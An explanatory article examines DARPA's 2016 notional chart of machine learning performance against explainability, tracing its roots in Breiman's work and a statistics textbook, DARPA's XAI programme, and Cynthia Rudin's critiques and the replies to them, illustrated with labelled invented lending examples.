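# The DARPA chart of performance against explainability, and its critics

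## What does the chart show, and what does it claim?

The DARPA chart ranks types of machine learning model by how well they predict and how easily people can explain what they do. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn rules from examples. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, produced the chart in 2016 for a new programme on explainable AI. On the chart, the models that predict best are the hardest to explain. Papers and slides have reproduced it ever since to illustrate a general trade-off, but researchers still disagree about whether that trade-off is real.

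### The drawing

The chart in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for researchers who might apply to the programme, has two parts. One is a map of names headed "Learning Techniques (today)". The other is a small plot headed "Explainability (notional)", with "Prediction Accuracy" on the vertical axis and "Explainability" on the horizontal axis. Neither axis has numbers. The plot slopes down from accurate models that are hard to explain, at the upper left, to less accurate models that are easy to explain, at the lower right.

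The simplest version of the chart, which Turek used in *Explainable AI (XAI)* after taking over the programme in 2019, has five labels. They run from deep learning at the upper left through random forests, support vector machines and Bayes nets to decision trees at the lower right. The 2016 version is more crowded and mixes broad families, such as neural nets, graphical models and ensemble methods, with specific techniques within them.

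The vertical axis later became "Learning Performance" in Gunning's (2017) update on the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Its meaning seems to have stayed the same, since the programme's web page, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes learning performance as prediction accuracy.

A second version of the chart adds DARPA's aim beside the words "New Approach". The aim is to create techniques that "produce more explainable models, while maintaining a high level of learning performance", which on the plot means moving right without moving down. Three strategies accompany this aim. "Deep explanation" would alter deep learning so that it learns features people can recognise. "Interpretable models" would learn more structured or causal models from the start. "Model induction" would probe a finished model from outside and infer a simpler, approximate one that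 people can understand. The 2017 slides also include a simpler plot with no techniques on it, only "Today" and "Tomorrow".

### The kinds of model

A neural net consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Deep learning uses nets with many layers, which can have millions of weights. A single weight means very little on its own.

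Ensemble methods combine the predictions of many models. The only one labeled on the chart is the random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data. Boosted trees, which are not labeled, are also an ensemble method. They add up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

A support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary between two classes, such as borrowers who repay and borrowers who default, and puts it where the gap on either side is widest. Only the cases nearest the boundary, the "support vectors", determine its position. The simplest boundary is flat, but it can also curve, which makes it much harder to describe.

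A graphical model is a network whose nodes stand for quantities and whose links show direct dependence between them. In a Bayesian belief net, the links are arrows with probabilities attached. One arrow might run from losing a job to missing a payment. An expert can inspect these arrows one at a time, which is presumably why Bayes nets are near the explainable end of the chart. Several abbreviations on the 2016 map, such as CRFs (conditional random fields) and MLNs (Markov logic networks), refer to related models.

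The remaining labels are decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions, and "Statistical Models", which is broad enough to cover much of the rest. Linear and logistic regression, which give each input one weight and are among the easiest models to interpret, have no label of their own.

### A tree and a forest

In an invented example, a lender has records of 1,000 past loans, 100 of which ended in default. The records are tabular data, in which each row is a loan and each column has a meaning of its own, such as income or years in the current job. In a photograph, by contrast, the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself.

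The lender uses these records to grow a decision tree with three splits. The first separates applicants who missed a payment in the past year from those who didn't. The second divides those who missed a payment by whether their debts exceed half a year's income, and the third divides the rest by whether they have been in their current job for less than two years. Every loan ends up in one of four groups, and its predicted risk is the share of loans in that group that defaulted.

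| Group | Loans | Defaults | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment, larger debts | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Missed a payment, smaller debts | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| No missed payment, newer job | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| No missed payment, longer in job | 500 | 10 | 2% |

A loan officer could read this whole model to a refused applicant over the phone. The applicant could reply that the missed payment was the bank's mistake, and both would see at once that the risk should drop from 40% to 10% or 2%, depending on the applicant's job.

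If the lender trains a random forest of 500 trees on the same records, with about 60 splits in each, the model has about 30,000 splits. To score one applicant, the computer follows one path through each tree, with perhaps eight questions per path, and averages the 500 answers. Each question is as simple as the three above, but nobody can keep all 4,000 or so in mind, and the missed payment now matters in hundreds of places, by a different amount in each.

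The lender may still want the forest. The small tree can produce only four different risk estimates, and changing a few records in its training data might change its first split. Averaging many trees reduces the effect of any one tree's errors, so forests usually predict better than single trees.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. The forest is a black box because of its size. The three-question tree would be one too if the lender kept it secret.

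### What "accuracy" measures

Accuracy, strictly, is the share of cases that a model gets right. It can mislead badly when one outcome is rare. None of the tree's four groups has a default risk above 50%, so a lender who uses the tree to guess the likelier outcome will guess "repays" for everybody and be right on 900 of 1,000 loans. A rule that ignores the applicant does just as well. If the lender instead predicts default for the riskiest group, accuracy falls to 88%, even though the model now catches 40 of the 100 defaulters.

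Researchers therefore often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a loan that ended in default) above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The lender's records contain 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. With ties counted as half, the tree gets 72,000 of them right, for an AUC of 0.80. The rule that ignores the applicant ties every pair and scores 0.5. (A proper test would use loans that the tree had not learned from.)

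Two models can have the same accuracy but very different AUCs. The chart's vertical axis could represent either measure, and the order of the models could depend on the choice.

### What "explainability" covers

The horizontal axis is harder to pin down, because "explainability" runs together two things that the loan example keeps apart.

The three-question tree is an interpretable model, which Rudin defines as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people know about the subject. The tree is its own explanation. The forest needs a post-hoc explanation, an account of its predictions that a separate method produces after training. For instance, the lender might train a new small tree to imitate the forest and show that tree to applicants.

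*Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes a post-hoc method for SVMs that finds the support vectors nearest to a refused loan applicant, as a sign of how close the applicant came to getting the loan. Another post-hoc method estimates how much each input contributed to the refusal.

The difference matters because an imitation can be wrong about the original. Rudin points out that an explanation which agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader doesn't know which cases are wrong. Even where the two agree, the imitation may use different variables. The forest might never have used an applicant's age, while the small tree that imitates it splits on age because age correlates with years in the job. An applicant given the tree's explanation would then wrongly object that the lender had used age.

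DARPA chose the broader word on purpose. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations. That aim is reasonable for a research programme, but it makes explainability an awkward axis for a chart. If the lender's forest gets a good small tree as its explainer, it moves to the right on DARPA's understanding of explainability but not on Rudin's, since its 30,000 splits are no easier to follow than before. Using an interpretable model and using model induction therefore both count as progress in the same direction on DARPA's chart, although only the former changes the model that makes the decision.

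Other researchers are also vague about these terms. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, finds that the field still has no formal definition of "interpretability" or "explainability" and that many researchers use the words interchangeably. The survey treats interpretability as a passive property of a model. A shallow decision tree, for example, is interpretable without any separate tool.

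### What "notional" means

In a briefing of this kind, "notional" means made up to illustrate an idea. The position of each label, including deep learning, represents a belief about that technique, not a score from training all the techniques on the same data.

The placement of the word "notional" also varies. On the 2016 slides it follows "Explainability" in the plot's heading, so a viewer might think that only the horizontal axis is a sketch. Turek applied it to the whole trade-off. Gunning and Aha call the figure a "notional graph" in their text, but the word appears in neither the printed figure nor its caption, so anyone who sees only a copy of the figure will miss it.

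When the chart appeared in 2016, its horizontal axis was almost certainly notional. Gunning proposes in his slides that users could test an explanation by rating its clarity, predicting what the system will do next, or doing a task with its help. Gunning and Aha add that such tests need experiments with people, because no automatic measure of explainability is adequate. The programme held its first formal evaluations in autumn 2018.

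The chart's axes have no scales, so the distances on it have no meaning. The drop from deep learning to decision trees might be one percentage point of accuracy or thirty, so readers can't tell how much accuracy they would lose by using an explainable model. The chart shows only an order, with better prediction at one end and easier explanation at the other.

### Two claims in one picture

People draw two conclusions from that order. The first, the claim about families, is that the kinds of model that predict better are generally harder to explain. This is the one that DARPA's own wording supports. Gunning and Aha write that the highest-performing methods are "often" the least explainable, contrasting deep learning with decision trees. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) similarly says that the trade-off holds "usually, but not necessarily", and that it also depends on data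 quality.

The other conclusion is that, on a particular task with particular data, the best interpretable model predicts worse than the best model of any kind. This claim about a task does not follow from the claim about families.

The lender from the earlier example and a hypothetical insurer that wants to spot damaged roofs in photographs each try four models. Two are interpretable: the small decision tree and a scoring system, which adds up a few whole-number points to estimate risk. The AUCs in the table are invented.

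| Model | Loan records | Roof photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Scoring system | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Deep learning | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The averages follow the chart's order, with deep learning highest, then the forest, then the decision tree, so the claim about families is true in this example. The claim about a task is also true for the insurer, because replacing deep learning with a scoring system would lower AUC by 0.33. It is false for the lender, because the scoring system does as well as the forest and slightly better than deep learning. The lender can therefore use the scoring system, which fits on an index card, without losing performance.

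This is possible for two reasons. First, a single task, here the photographs, can account for most of the pattern in an average over tasks. Second, the typical model in a family may be weaker than the best interpretable model available. The lender's small tree does perform worse than the forest, as the chart suggests, but the lender could have used an interpretable model other than a tree.

There is also a reason for the split between loan records and photographs. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, notes that the rule "more complex is more accurate" can fail when the data are structured and their features meaningful, as in the lender's table. The rule can hold when the function to be learned is complex and there are enough varied data to learn it from. Only an experiment can show whether real loan records behave like the invented ones. But a lender choosing a model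 needs the first column of that table, and the chart gives at best a rough idea of the last column.

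## Where did the chart come from, and what did DARPA say about it?

The idea behind the DARPA chart is at least fifteen years older than the chart. Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had helped develop decision trees and random forests, argued in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity conflict when the goal is prediction. Unlike DARPA, he supported this claim with test results.

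### Grades for trees and forests

In his paper, Breiman mostly criticizes his own profession. He estimated that 98% of statisticians began by assuming a form for the process behind their data, such as a linear regression. They drew conclusions from the fitted model, often without checking how well it predicted. He preferred the approach of the other 2%, who treated the process as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted new cases well.

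The best algorithms were hard to interpret, a problem he called the Occam dilemma, after the old rule that simpler is better. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote, and he graded two methods as examples. Decision trees got an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because it is so hard to trace how 100 trees arrived at a vote. On DARPA's axes, these grades would put random forests at the upper left and decision trees at the lower right, where the chart has them.

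The A+ for trees rests on an anecdote. In the late 1970s Breiman studied delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed a large decision tree to the state's judges. One split separated out District N, where cases took longer. As Breiman was leaving, he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people in District N were "dragging their feet". The judge clearly understood that split, but we can't tell from the story whether he could have followed the whole tree.

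The grades for prediction have better support. Breiman compared single trees with forests on ten datasets. For the five smaller ones, he set aside a random tenth of the cases, trained both models on the rest and tested them on that tenth. He repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The five larger datasets came with separate test cases. Half of his results are below, as the percentage of test cases each model got wrong.

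| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest made fewer errors on all ten datasets. It cut errors by almost three quarters on the letters data, but by less than a twentieth on the diabetes data. A lender that kept a single tree would lose about one percentage point of accuracy if its records resembled the diabetes data, and more than eight if they resembled the glass data.

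These results support the claim about families, at least for trees and forests. They can't settle the claim about a task, because a single tree is the only interpretable model in the comparison. Breiman also grew those trees with CART, which he and three colleagues had published in 1984. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that CART relies on rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best tree overall, so it may miss an accurate small tree.

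The dilemma looks milder in a medical example later in Breiman's paper than it does in his grades. The data describe 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. Guessing that every patient survived would give an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4%, and a random forest had one of 12.3%.

Breiman then checked which variables the forest relied on. He shuffled the values of one variable among the patients, so that it no longer carried any information, and measured how much the forest's error rate rose. Two variables stood out, and they turned out to carry much the same information. When he gave logistic regression only one of them, it got 15.7% wrong. A model with a single input had beaten the regression that used all 19, and it trailed the forest by about five patients out of 155. (He had found that variable using the same patients, so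 the 15.7% may be slightly flattering.)

Breiman himself concluded that a model needn't be simple to be informative, because the forest had led him to the variables that mattered and the full regression had not. He advised people to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". Shuffling a variable to see how the errors change is a kind of post-hoc explanation. So Breiman thought there was a way around his own dilemma, and part of DARPA's programme later used a similar approach.

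### A textbook figure with a different axis

A figure that looks more like DARPA's chart appears in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, a 2013 textbook by James, Witten and colleagues. The section is called "The Trade-Off Between Prediction Accuracy and Model Interpretability", but the figure plots interpretability against flexibility, the range of shapes a method can fit, rather than accuracy.

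In a blog post about the figure, Bellemare uses the example of ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression. The figure places it low on flexibility because it can fit only a linear relationship between input and outcome, and high on interpretability because the coefficient on an input estimates how much the outcome changes when that input goes up by one unit.

The figure is a teaching diagram and contains no measurements, so its support comes from reasoning of this kind. The reasoning is fairly convincing for flexibility. A straight line takes one number to describe, a curve takes more, and a surface that bends differently for every combination of inputs may have no short description.

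But *Trade-Off*, a set of online teaching notes, warns that a very flexible method can predict less accurately because of overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of the training data along with the real pattern. Suppose the lender from the earlier example kept splitting its tree until each of the 1,000 loans had its own group. The tree would be right about every loan in the records, but it would score a new applicant based on one past borrower, who may have defaulted because of a car accident.

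A reader can therefore accept the textbook figure and reject the DARPA chart without contradiction. To infer the chart from the figure, the reader has to assume that more flexible models are more accurate, and whether they are depends on the data.

There is no sign that DARPA copied either source. The reference list in its call for proposals includes neither Breiman's paper nor the textbook.

### The call for proposals and the slides

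DARPA posted the call on 10 August 2016. Before that, it had spent a year surveying researchers and working out the programme's goals, as Gunning, Turek and two colleagues recall in a 2021 retrospective in the journal *Applied AI Letters*.

Gunning wrote in the call that "there is an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, but he cited nothing to support this. His closest thing to an argument is a short history of AI in the call's introduction. Early systems applied logic to symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps as an explanation. But they were expensive to build and broke down in messy real situations. Newer systems learned their own internal representations from data, which made them more effective but harder to explain.

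This is reasonable as history, but it compares systems that reasoned over readable symbols with models that learned their own representations. The lender is choosing between a scoring system and a forest that both learn from the same records, so it can learn very little about which to use from the failures of early AI.

The chart was in Gunning's slides the next day, when DARPA briefed researchers who might apply. It appears on four consecutive slides. The first shows the techniques, the plot and the programme's aim, and each of the next three adds one strategy for reaching that aim.

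The chart probably wasn't in the call, though critics have credited it to that document. The call's description of the programme has six numbered figures, which, according to their captions, cover the XAI concept, the emphasis of the research, the areas for test problems, the framework for measuring explanations, the programme's structure and its schedule. No caption mentions a plot of accuracy against explainability, so the slides are the safer source to cite.

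Although the call and the slides are only a day apart, the distinction between them matters a little because each has a qualification that the other lacks. In the call, DARPA claims that the best methods are "often" the least explainable, but doesn't describe the trade-off as "notional". On the slides, DARPA labels the plot "notional" but drops the word "often" and gives every technique a fixed place, so someone who saw only the picture would miss DARPA's admission that there are exceptions.

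### Three ways to improve on the chart

DARPA seems to have meant that the tension between performance and explainability was inherent only in a weak sense. If it were strictly inherent, there would have been little point in paying people to reduce it. The chart also covers only the techniques of "today", and the call describes a "trade space" in which the programme would give developers more options. The three strategies on the chart are ways to add those options.

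Deep explanation is the attempt to make the most accurate models easier to explain. Gunning's call lists choices that researchers could adjust during training, including the data, the arrangement of layers and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Researchers might also find out which concepts particular units in a network respond to, or train a second network to put explanations into words. The Gunning slides of November 2017 include one such explanation, which identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown.

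A sentence of this kind, like other post-hoc explanations, may be wrong about the original model. The call says that a second network might generate explanations without explicitly identifying the original network's features.

The second strategy, interpretable models, starts from the other end of the chart. The call's first example is the Bayesian rule list. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first that applies gives the prediction. The lender's small tree is easy to rewrite as one:

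- If the applicant missed a payment and has larger debts, the risk is 40%.
- Otherwise, if the applicant missed a payment, the risk is 20%.
- Otherwise, if the applicant has been in the job for less than two years, the risk is 10%.
- Otherwise, the risk is 2%.

The Bayesian method weighs many possible lists against the data, with a preference for short ones. Letham, Rudin, McCormick and Madigan described it in a 2015 paper that the call cites. Cynthia Rudin later became a leading critic of the chart. DARPA was therefore aware of her kind of model but expected less from it. In the call, DARPA described interpretable techniques as worth pursuing "even if their performance is less than optimal", but gave no comparison to show that they would perform worse.

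Model induction doesn't change the original model and uses only its inputs and outputs. The call's example is a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. With the lender's forest, such a program might raise an applicant's income slightly, then lower the debts, then remove the missed payment, and record how much the predicted risk changed each time. The approach is appealing because it works for almost any model, including one that the lender bought and can't inspect.

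In the call, DARPA also suggests that richer versions could "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. The word is revealing because people who rationalise a decision give a reason that sounds good, whether or not it was the real one.

The 2021 retrospective describes how the strategies were supposed to fit together. Developers who needed high performance would find more explainable deep learning techniques, and developers who needed explainability would find better-performing interpretable models. On the chart, the deep learning techniques would move right and the interpretable models would move up. DARPA therefore thought interpretable models had room to improve, which most copies of the chart don't convey.

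### Video and drones

The programme's test problems help to explain why deep learning worried DARPA so much. In its call, DARPA asked for problems in two areas, neither of which much resembles the spreadsheet data a lender uses.

The first area was data analytics. An intelligence analyst has to decide which recommendations to pursue from a system that searches large collections of images, video and other data. The example on Gunning's slides is a scene of two trucks being loaded. The second area was autonomy. An operator sends a simulated drone on missions and has to decide which future tasks to trust it with. The drone's software learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow.

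By November 2017 the candidates listed in the Gunning update included answering questions about pictures, recognising activities in video, playing the strategy game StarCraft II and driving a simulated vehicle. These are much closer to the insurer's roof photographs than to the loan records, and the claim about a task is most plausible for such problems. The call also invited work on structured data, and it named Kaggle, a competition site that hosts many tabular datasets, as one place to find test problems. But people designing a programme around drones and video had little reason to ask whether a scoring system could match a forest on a table of loans. The chart isn't labelled as having been drawn with such problems in mind, and people have since applied it to every kind of data.

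DARPA planned measurements that could have tested the chart. Under Gunning's call, teams would spend 18 months on problems of their own choosing and then 30 months on common problems set by a government evaluator. The evaluator would measure how well each system performed and how much its explanations helped users, and would run existing techniques on the same problems as a baseline. One diagram on the 2016 slides includes an evaluation plot with "Learning Performance" and "Explanation Effectiveness" as its axes. DARPA could have used the results from the common problems to place at least some techniques on that plot.

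This part of the plan changed. The retrospective says it soon seemed more valuable to explore a variety of approaches across many kinds of problem than to hold every team to a common set. The teams could still run careful experiments. Gunning and Aha describe a design in which some people use a system with full, partial or no explanations, and others use a standard system that can't explain itself. Such an experiment can show whether explanations help on one problem. But scores from StarCraft and from questions about pictures have no common scale, so the results from different teams could not have produced a measured version of the chart.

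### From "there is" to "assumed"

DARPA kept using the chart while the programme ran, with small changes to its labels.

| Date | Version | Vertical axis | Where "notional" stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Gunning, slides for applicants | Prediction Accuracy | After "Explainability" |
| November 2017 | Gunning, programme update | Learning Performance | After "Explainability" |
| Summer 2019 | Gunning and Aha, magazine article | Learning Performance | In the article's text only |
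| July 2021 | *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's slides | Learning Performance | In the chart's title |

The new axis label, "learning performance", suited the autonomy problems better, since a drone's success depends on completing missions as well as predicting correctly. But the label could refer to almost any measure of success, which made the chart's claim broader and harder to test than a claim about accuracy, such as that a random forest predicts defaults more accurately than a decision tree.

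Turek's version is the most careful. He moved "notional" to the title, dated the techniques "circa 2016", and put them under the heading "Previous State of the Art". A second slide added a set of "XAI Techniques" to the plot. So by 2021, DARPA was presenting the original chart as a sketch of the field five years earlier.

The written claim changed too, becoming more cautious in one way and stronger in another. The call had "There is an inherent tension", but Gunning and Aha wrote in 2019 that "There seems to be" one. In the same sentence, they changed the description of the most explainable methods from "less accurate" to "the least accurate". That is a stronger claim because a decision tree can be less accurate than deep learning and still beat several other methods.

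The retrospective says that the programme "assumed" an inherent tension between performance and explainability, and defends the assumption as consistent with the research results of the time. It then reports that the programme had found evidence that explainability can instead improve performance.

The retrospective's reason is that training a system to produce explanations gives it more to learn from. A bird classifier that learns only from species names might pick up on the trees in the background, because woodpeckers are often photographed on trunks. If it also has to produce the words "red spot on its crown", it gets penalised for ignoring the crown, and what it learns about crowns may help it identify birds in unfamiliar places. The retrospective presents this reason as an intuition, allows that the effect may not hold in all cases, and says that finding out when it does will still take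 significant research.

*Explainable AI (XAI)* has some figures under the heading "XAI can improve ML performance". They come from Guided Zoom, a technique from a team at Berkeley. Unlike the technique in the bird example, Guided Zoom acts on a prediction that the network has already made. It compares the parts of the image that the network used as evidence with the evidence that the network relied on for the same class during training. If the two don't match, it can revise the prediction. This is most useful for classes that look very similar, such as variants of the same aircraft.

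Guided Zoom raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a dataset of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are modest, but they go against the idea that explanations must reduce accuracy. They are less useful for testing the order on the chart, because they come from comparing a deep network with the same kind of network plus an extra step, rather than with an interpretable model.

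## What do critics say is wrong with the chart itself?

The chart's main critic is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In a 2018 workshop paper, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she reprinted the chart and captioned it "an imaginary illustration". She called it "a fictional depiction" in an expanded version of the paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. She said "This figure is phony baloney" in a 2021 talk, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*

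Some of her objections are only to the drawing, and DARPA could have met them with a better one. Her objections to the claim about a task would matter even if the chart didn't exist.

### No data and no units

Rudin points out that the chart wasn't generated from data and that its axes have no specific meaning. She doesn't mention in either paper that DARPA labelled the plot "notional". The label means DARPA didn't pass off a sketch as a measurement, but the chart is still wrong if it puts the models in the wrong order.

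The missing units on the horizontal axis are a harder problem, because there may be no single scale for it. Rudin argues that interpretability depends on the domain. For example, a rule list is easier to read if it has few conditions, but an image classifier doesn't become readable by using few pixels.

One can defend ranking models by explainability without units, just as one can say that a bicycle is easier to repair than a car. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023), largely a reply to Rudin, gives three reasons why some models are easier to understand: they are smaller, their parts stand for things people recognise, and their inputs interact in simpler ways. A small decision tree is easier to understand than a deep network for all three reasons.

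But these are properties of particular models, and the chart ranks types of model. Crook and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough decision tree may stop being explainable. The lender's three-question tree and a tree with 1,000 branches would have the same label on the chart. The lack of a scale also makes it hard to show that the chart is right. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, research on the trade-off can't proceed without standard measures of how good an explanation is.

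### Which models did DARPA compare?

The chart looks like the result of running several algorithms on one fixed dataset. Rudin asks which algorithms those would be, and suggests it would be unfair to compare CART, the 1984 program behind Breiman's trees, with a deep learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

CART picks the question that best separates the cases, then the best question within each resulting group, and never goes back to revise an earlier choice. Such a method, Rudin says, might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. She prefers programs that search for the best tree or rule list as a whole, by minimising

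error rate + λ × size of the model.

Here the size is the number of rules, and λ (lambda) is the extra error the analyst would accept to make the model one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01 and the lender has 1,000 loans, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least ten predictions.

Finding an optimal decision tree can be very slow. Crook and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Rudin accepts this, but reports that newer algorithms can find optimal or nearly optimal scoring systems within a few minutes if the number of variables is moderate. She also mentions a company whose 2017 decision trees, built with modern optimisation software, reportedly often did no better than CART. So people have to test on each dataset how much CART's age matters.

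The best defence of the chart on this point is that it summarised a field, not an experiment, and a summary of current practice can include an old algorithm if people still use it. This defends the chart's claim about families of algorithms but not its claim about a task.

A summary of the field may also reflect bias in the papers it draws on. Rudin argues that reviewers often reject papers that find little difference between algorithms, which encourages researchers to tune their own method carefully and competing methods poorly. On tables with meaningful columns, she says, tuning one algorithm can change its results more than switching to another. Some of the published differences in performance may therefore come from unequal tuning. This is plausible, but she doesn't estimate how many papers it affects, and people who publish new interpretable models have the same incentive.

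### Cutting a forest down

Rudin writes that anyone can create a trade-off artificially by removing parts of a complex model to make it less accurate. The lender could delete trees from its forest of 500, a hundred at a time. The model would get shorter and eventually less accurate, and a plot of the results would slope down much like DARPA's. But the plot would show only that the forest gets worse when trees are removed. It would not show how accurate the scoring system is, because that system wasn't made by removing trees from a forest.

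A possible reply is that Rudin's own formula penalizes each rule, which would be unnecessary if extra rules never reduced the error. So within a family of models, there is a real trade-off between size and error, at least on the training data.

The lender needs to know where the curve flattens. If the best list of five rules predicts new loans as well as the forest does, the lender loses no accuracy by stopping at five. This objection doesn't refute the claim about a task, but it does show that the way to test it is to compare the black box with the best small model rather than with a cut-down version of a large one.

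### The New York electrical grid

Rudin's most ambitious argument is that making a model interpretable can improve its accuracy. The chart appears to assume that the data are finished before anyone chooses a model. In practice, analysts fit a model, look at what it does, correct mistakes they find in the data, and fit the model again. If an interpretable model makes those mistakes easier to spot, it may eventually lead to better predictions, even if its predictions are slightly worse at first.

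Suppose the lender's clerks entered a zero whenever an applicant left "years in current job" blank, and many of those applicants were retired. The three-question tree would group them with people who had just started a job. A loan officer who read the tree might well notice that it treated retirees like new hires. In the forest, the same mistake would affect hundreds of splits that nobody would read.

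Rudin had seen something similar in a large project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The researchers ranked manholes by how likely they were to smoke, catch fire or explode, which helped the power company decide where to make repairs first. The data were messy and included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s and reports from a new inspection programme.

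On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The researchers achieved what Rudin calls significant improvements when they interpreted the results and reprocessed the data, because they corrected errors and discovered that some of their assumptions about the data were false. The most accurate models they found used a small number of meaningful inputs.

This is good evidence that the choice of algorithm can matter less than the state of the data. It is weaker evidence that the trade-off reverses. Rudin puts a number on the difference between algorithms but not on the gain from better data, and this is a single project described by one of its participants. The repairs might also have helped a black box. Once the lender has corrected its zeros, it can retrain the forest too, perhaps with these invented AUCs:

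| Model | Original records | Repaired records |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring system | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.84 |

A lender that compared the models only once, on the original records, would choose the forest and might never get past 0.81, while one that started with the scoring system would find the mistake and reach 0.84. In that sense Rudin is right that interpretability can improve accuracy. But the forest also reaches 0.84 on the repaired records, so the gain comes from the better data, not the form of the final model.

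By Rudin's own account, post-hoc explanations of a black box can reveal some faults in the data. She describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that was picking up on the word "portable", which appeared in the image because of the type of X-ray machine. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem.

Crook and colleagues object that Rudin allows analysts plenty of time to refine an interpretable model, but doesn't ask how well they could explain a black box with the same time and money. They suggest adding time to the chart as a third dimension. With a fixed amount of time, developers may have to choose between performance and explainability, but with more time they may be able to improve both. It's fair to ask for an equal comparison, but the grid project can't provide one, because no second team spent the same months studying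 a black box.

A fixed dataset also leaves out the mistakes people make when they enter data into a trained model. Rudin's example is a questionnaire of more than 130 items that courts use to assess defendants. If people mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With the lender's three questions, the figure would be 3%. A model that is more accurate on clean test data could therefore be less accurate in use. But the risk of a typing error depends on the number of inputs, not on whether the model is a black box. A random forest is a black box even if it has only three inputs, and Rudin believes the questionnaire's scoring method would be interpretable if its owner published it.

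### Can explanations rescue the black box?

If post-hoc explanations worked well enough, the lender could keep the forest and explain each refusal, and the trade-off would hardly matter. That was part of DARPA's plan, and others shared the hope. In a survey, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues (2019) redrew the trade-off, adding an area for the improvement that explanation methods might bring. They called their version "tentative". They also described an "approximation dilemma", in which an explanation has to be simple enough for its audience without oversimplifying the model.

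Rudin thinks this dilemma has no good solution when the stakes are high. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, the lender could use the explanation instead. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, like the one that is right only 90% of the time. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such an explanation, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

But the conclusion depends on nobody knowing which explanations are wrong, and the lender can identify some of them. If it uses a small tree to explain its forest, it can run both on every applicant and send the cases where they disagree to a loan officer. Applicants can't run this check themselves, but a regulator could require the lender to do it.

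Explanations that agree with the model's predictions are more of a problem than those that disagree, because they may still use the wrong variables. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it examined COMPAS, the proprietary score behind the courts' questionnaire. ProPublica built a linear model of the score, found that race mattered in its own model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may instead have used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, in a way that a linear model couldn't capture. Rudin would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

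An explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. Rudin shows two such maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the photograph mattered but not how the network used them.

These are serious problems, but they don't show that every post-hoc explanation is wrong. Suppose the lender tells an applicant, "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified." The lender can check this by changing the debt and running the forest again. If the forest approves the loan, the statement is true. Rudin has a different objection to explanations of this kind, which makes them less helpful but not false. Several changes might reverse the decision, and the lender doesn't know whether this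 applicant would find it easier to pay off debt or to get a better-paid job.

Crook and colleagues accept that Rudin's worry may hold for methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, but they think she underestimates methods that use the model's internal workings. They cite a test by Adebayo and others of whether saliency maps respond to the features that matter for a given answer. Some methods passed, including Grad-CAM, while Guided Backpropagation failed. Passing one test doesn't prove that a map is faithful, but the result suggests that people can tell better methods from worse ones.

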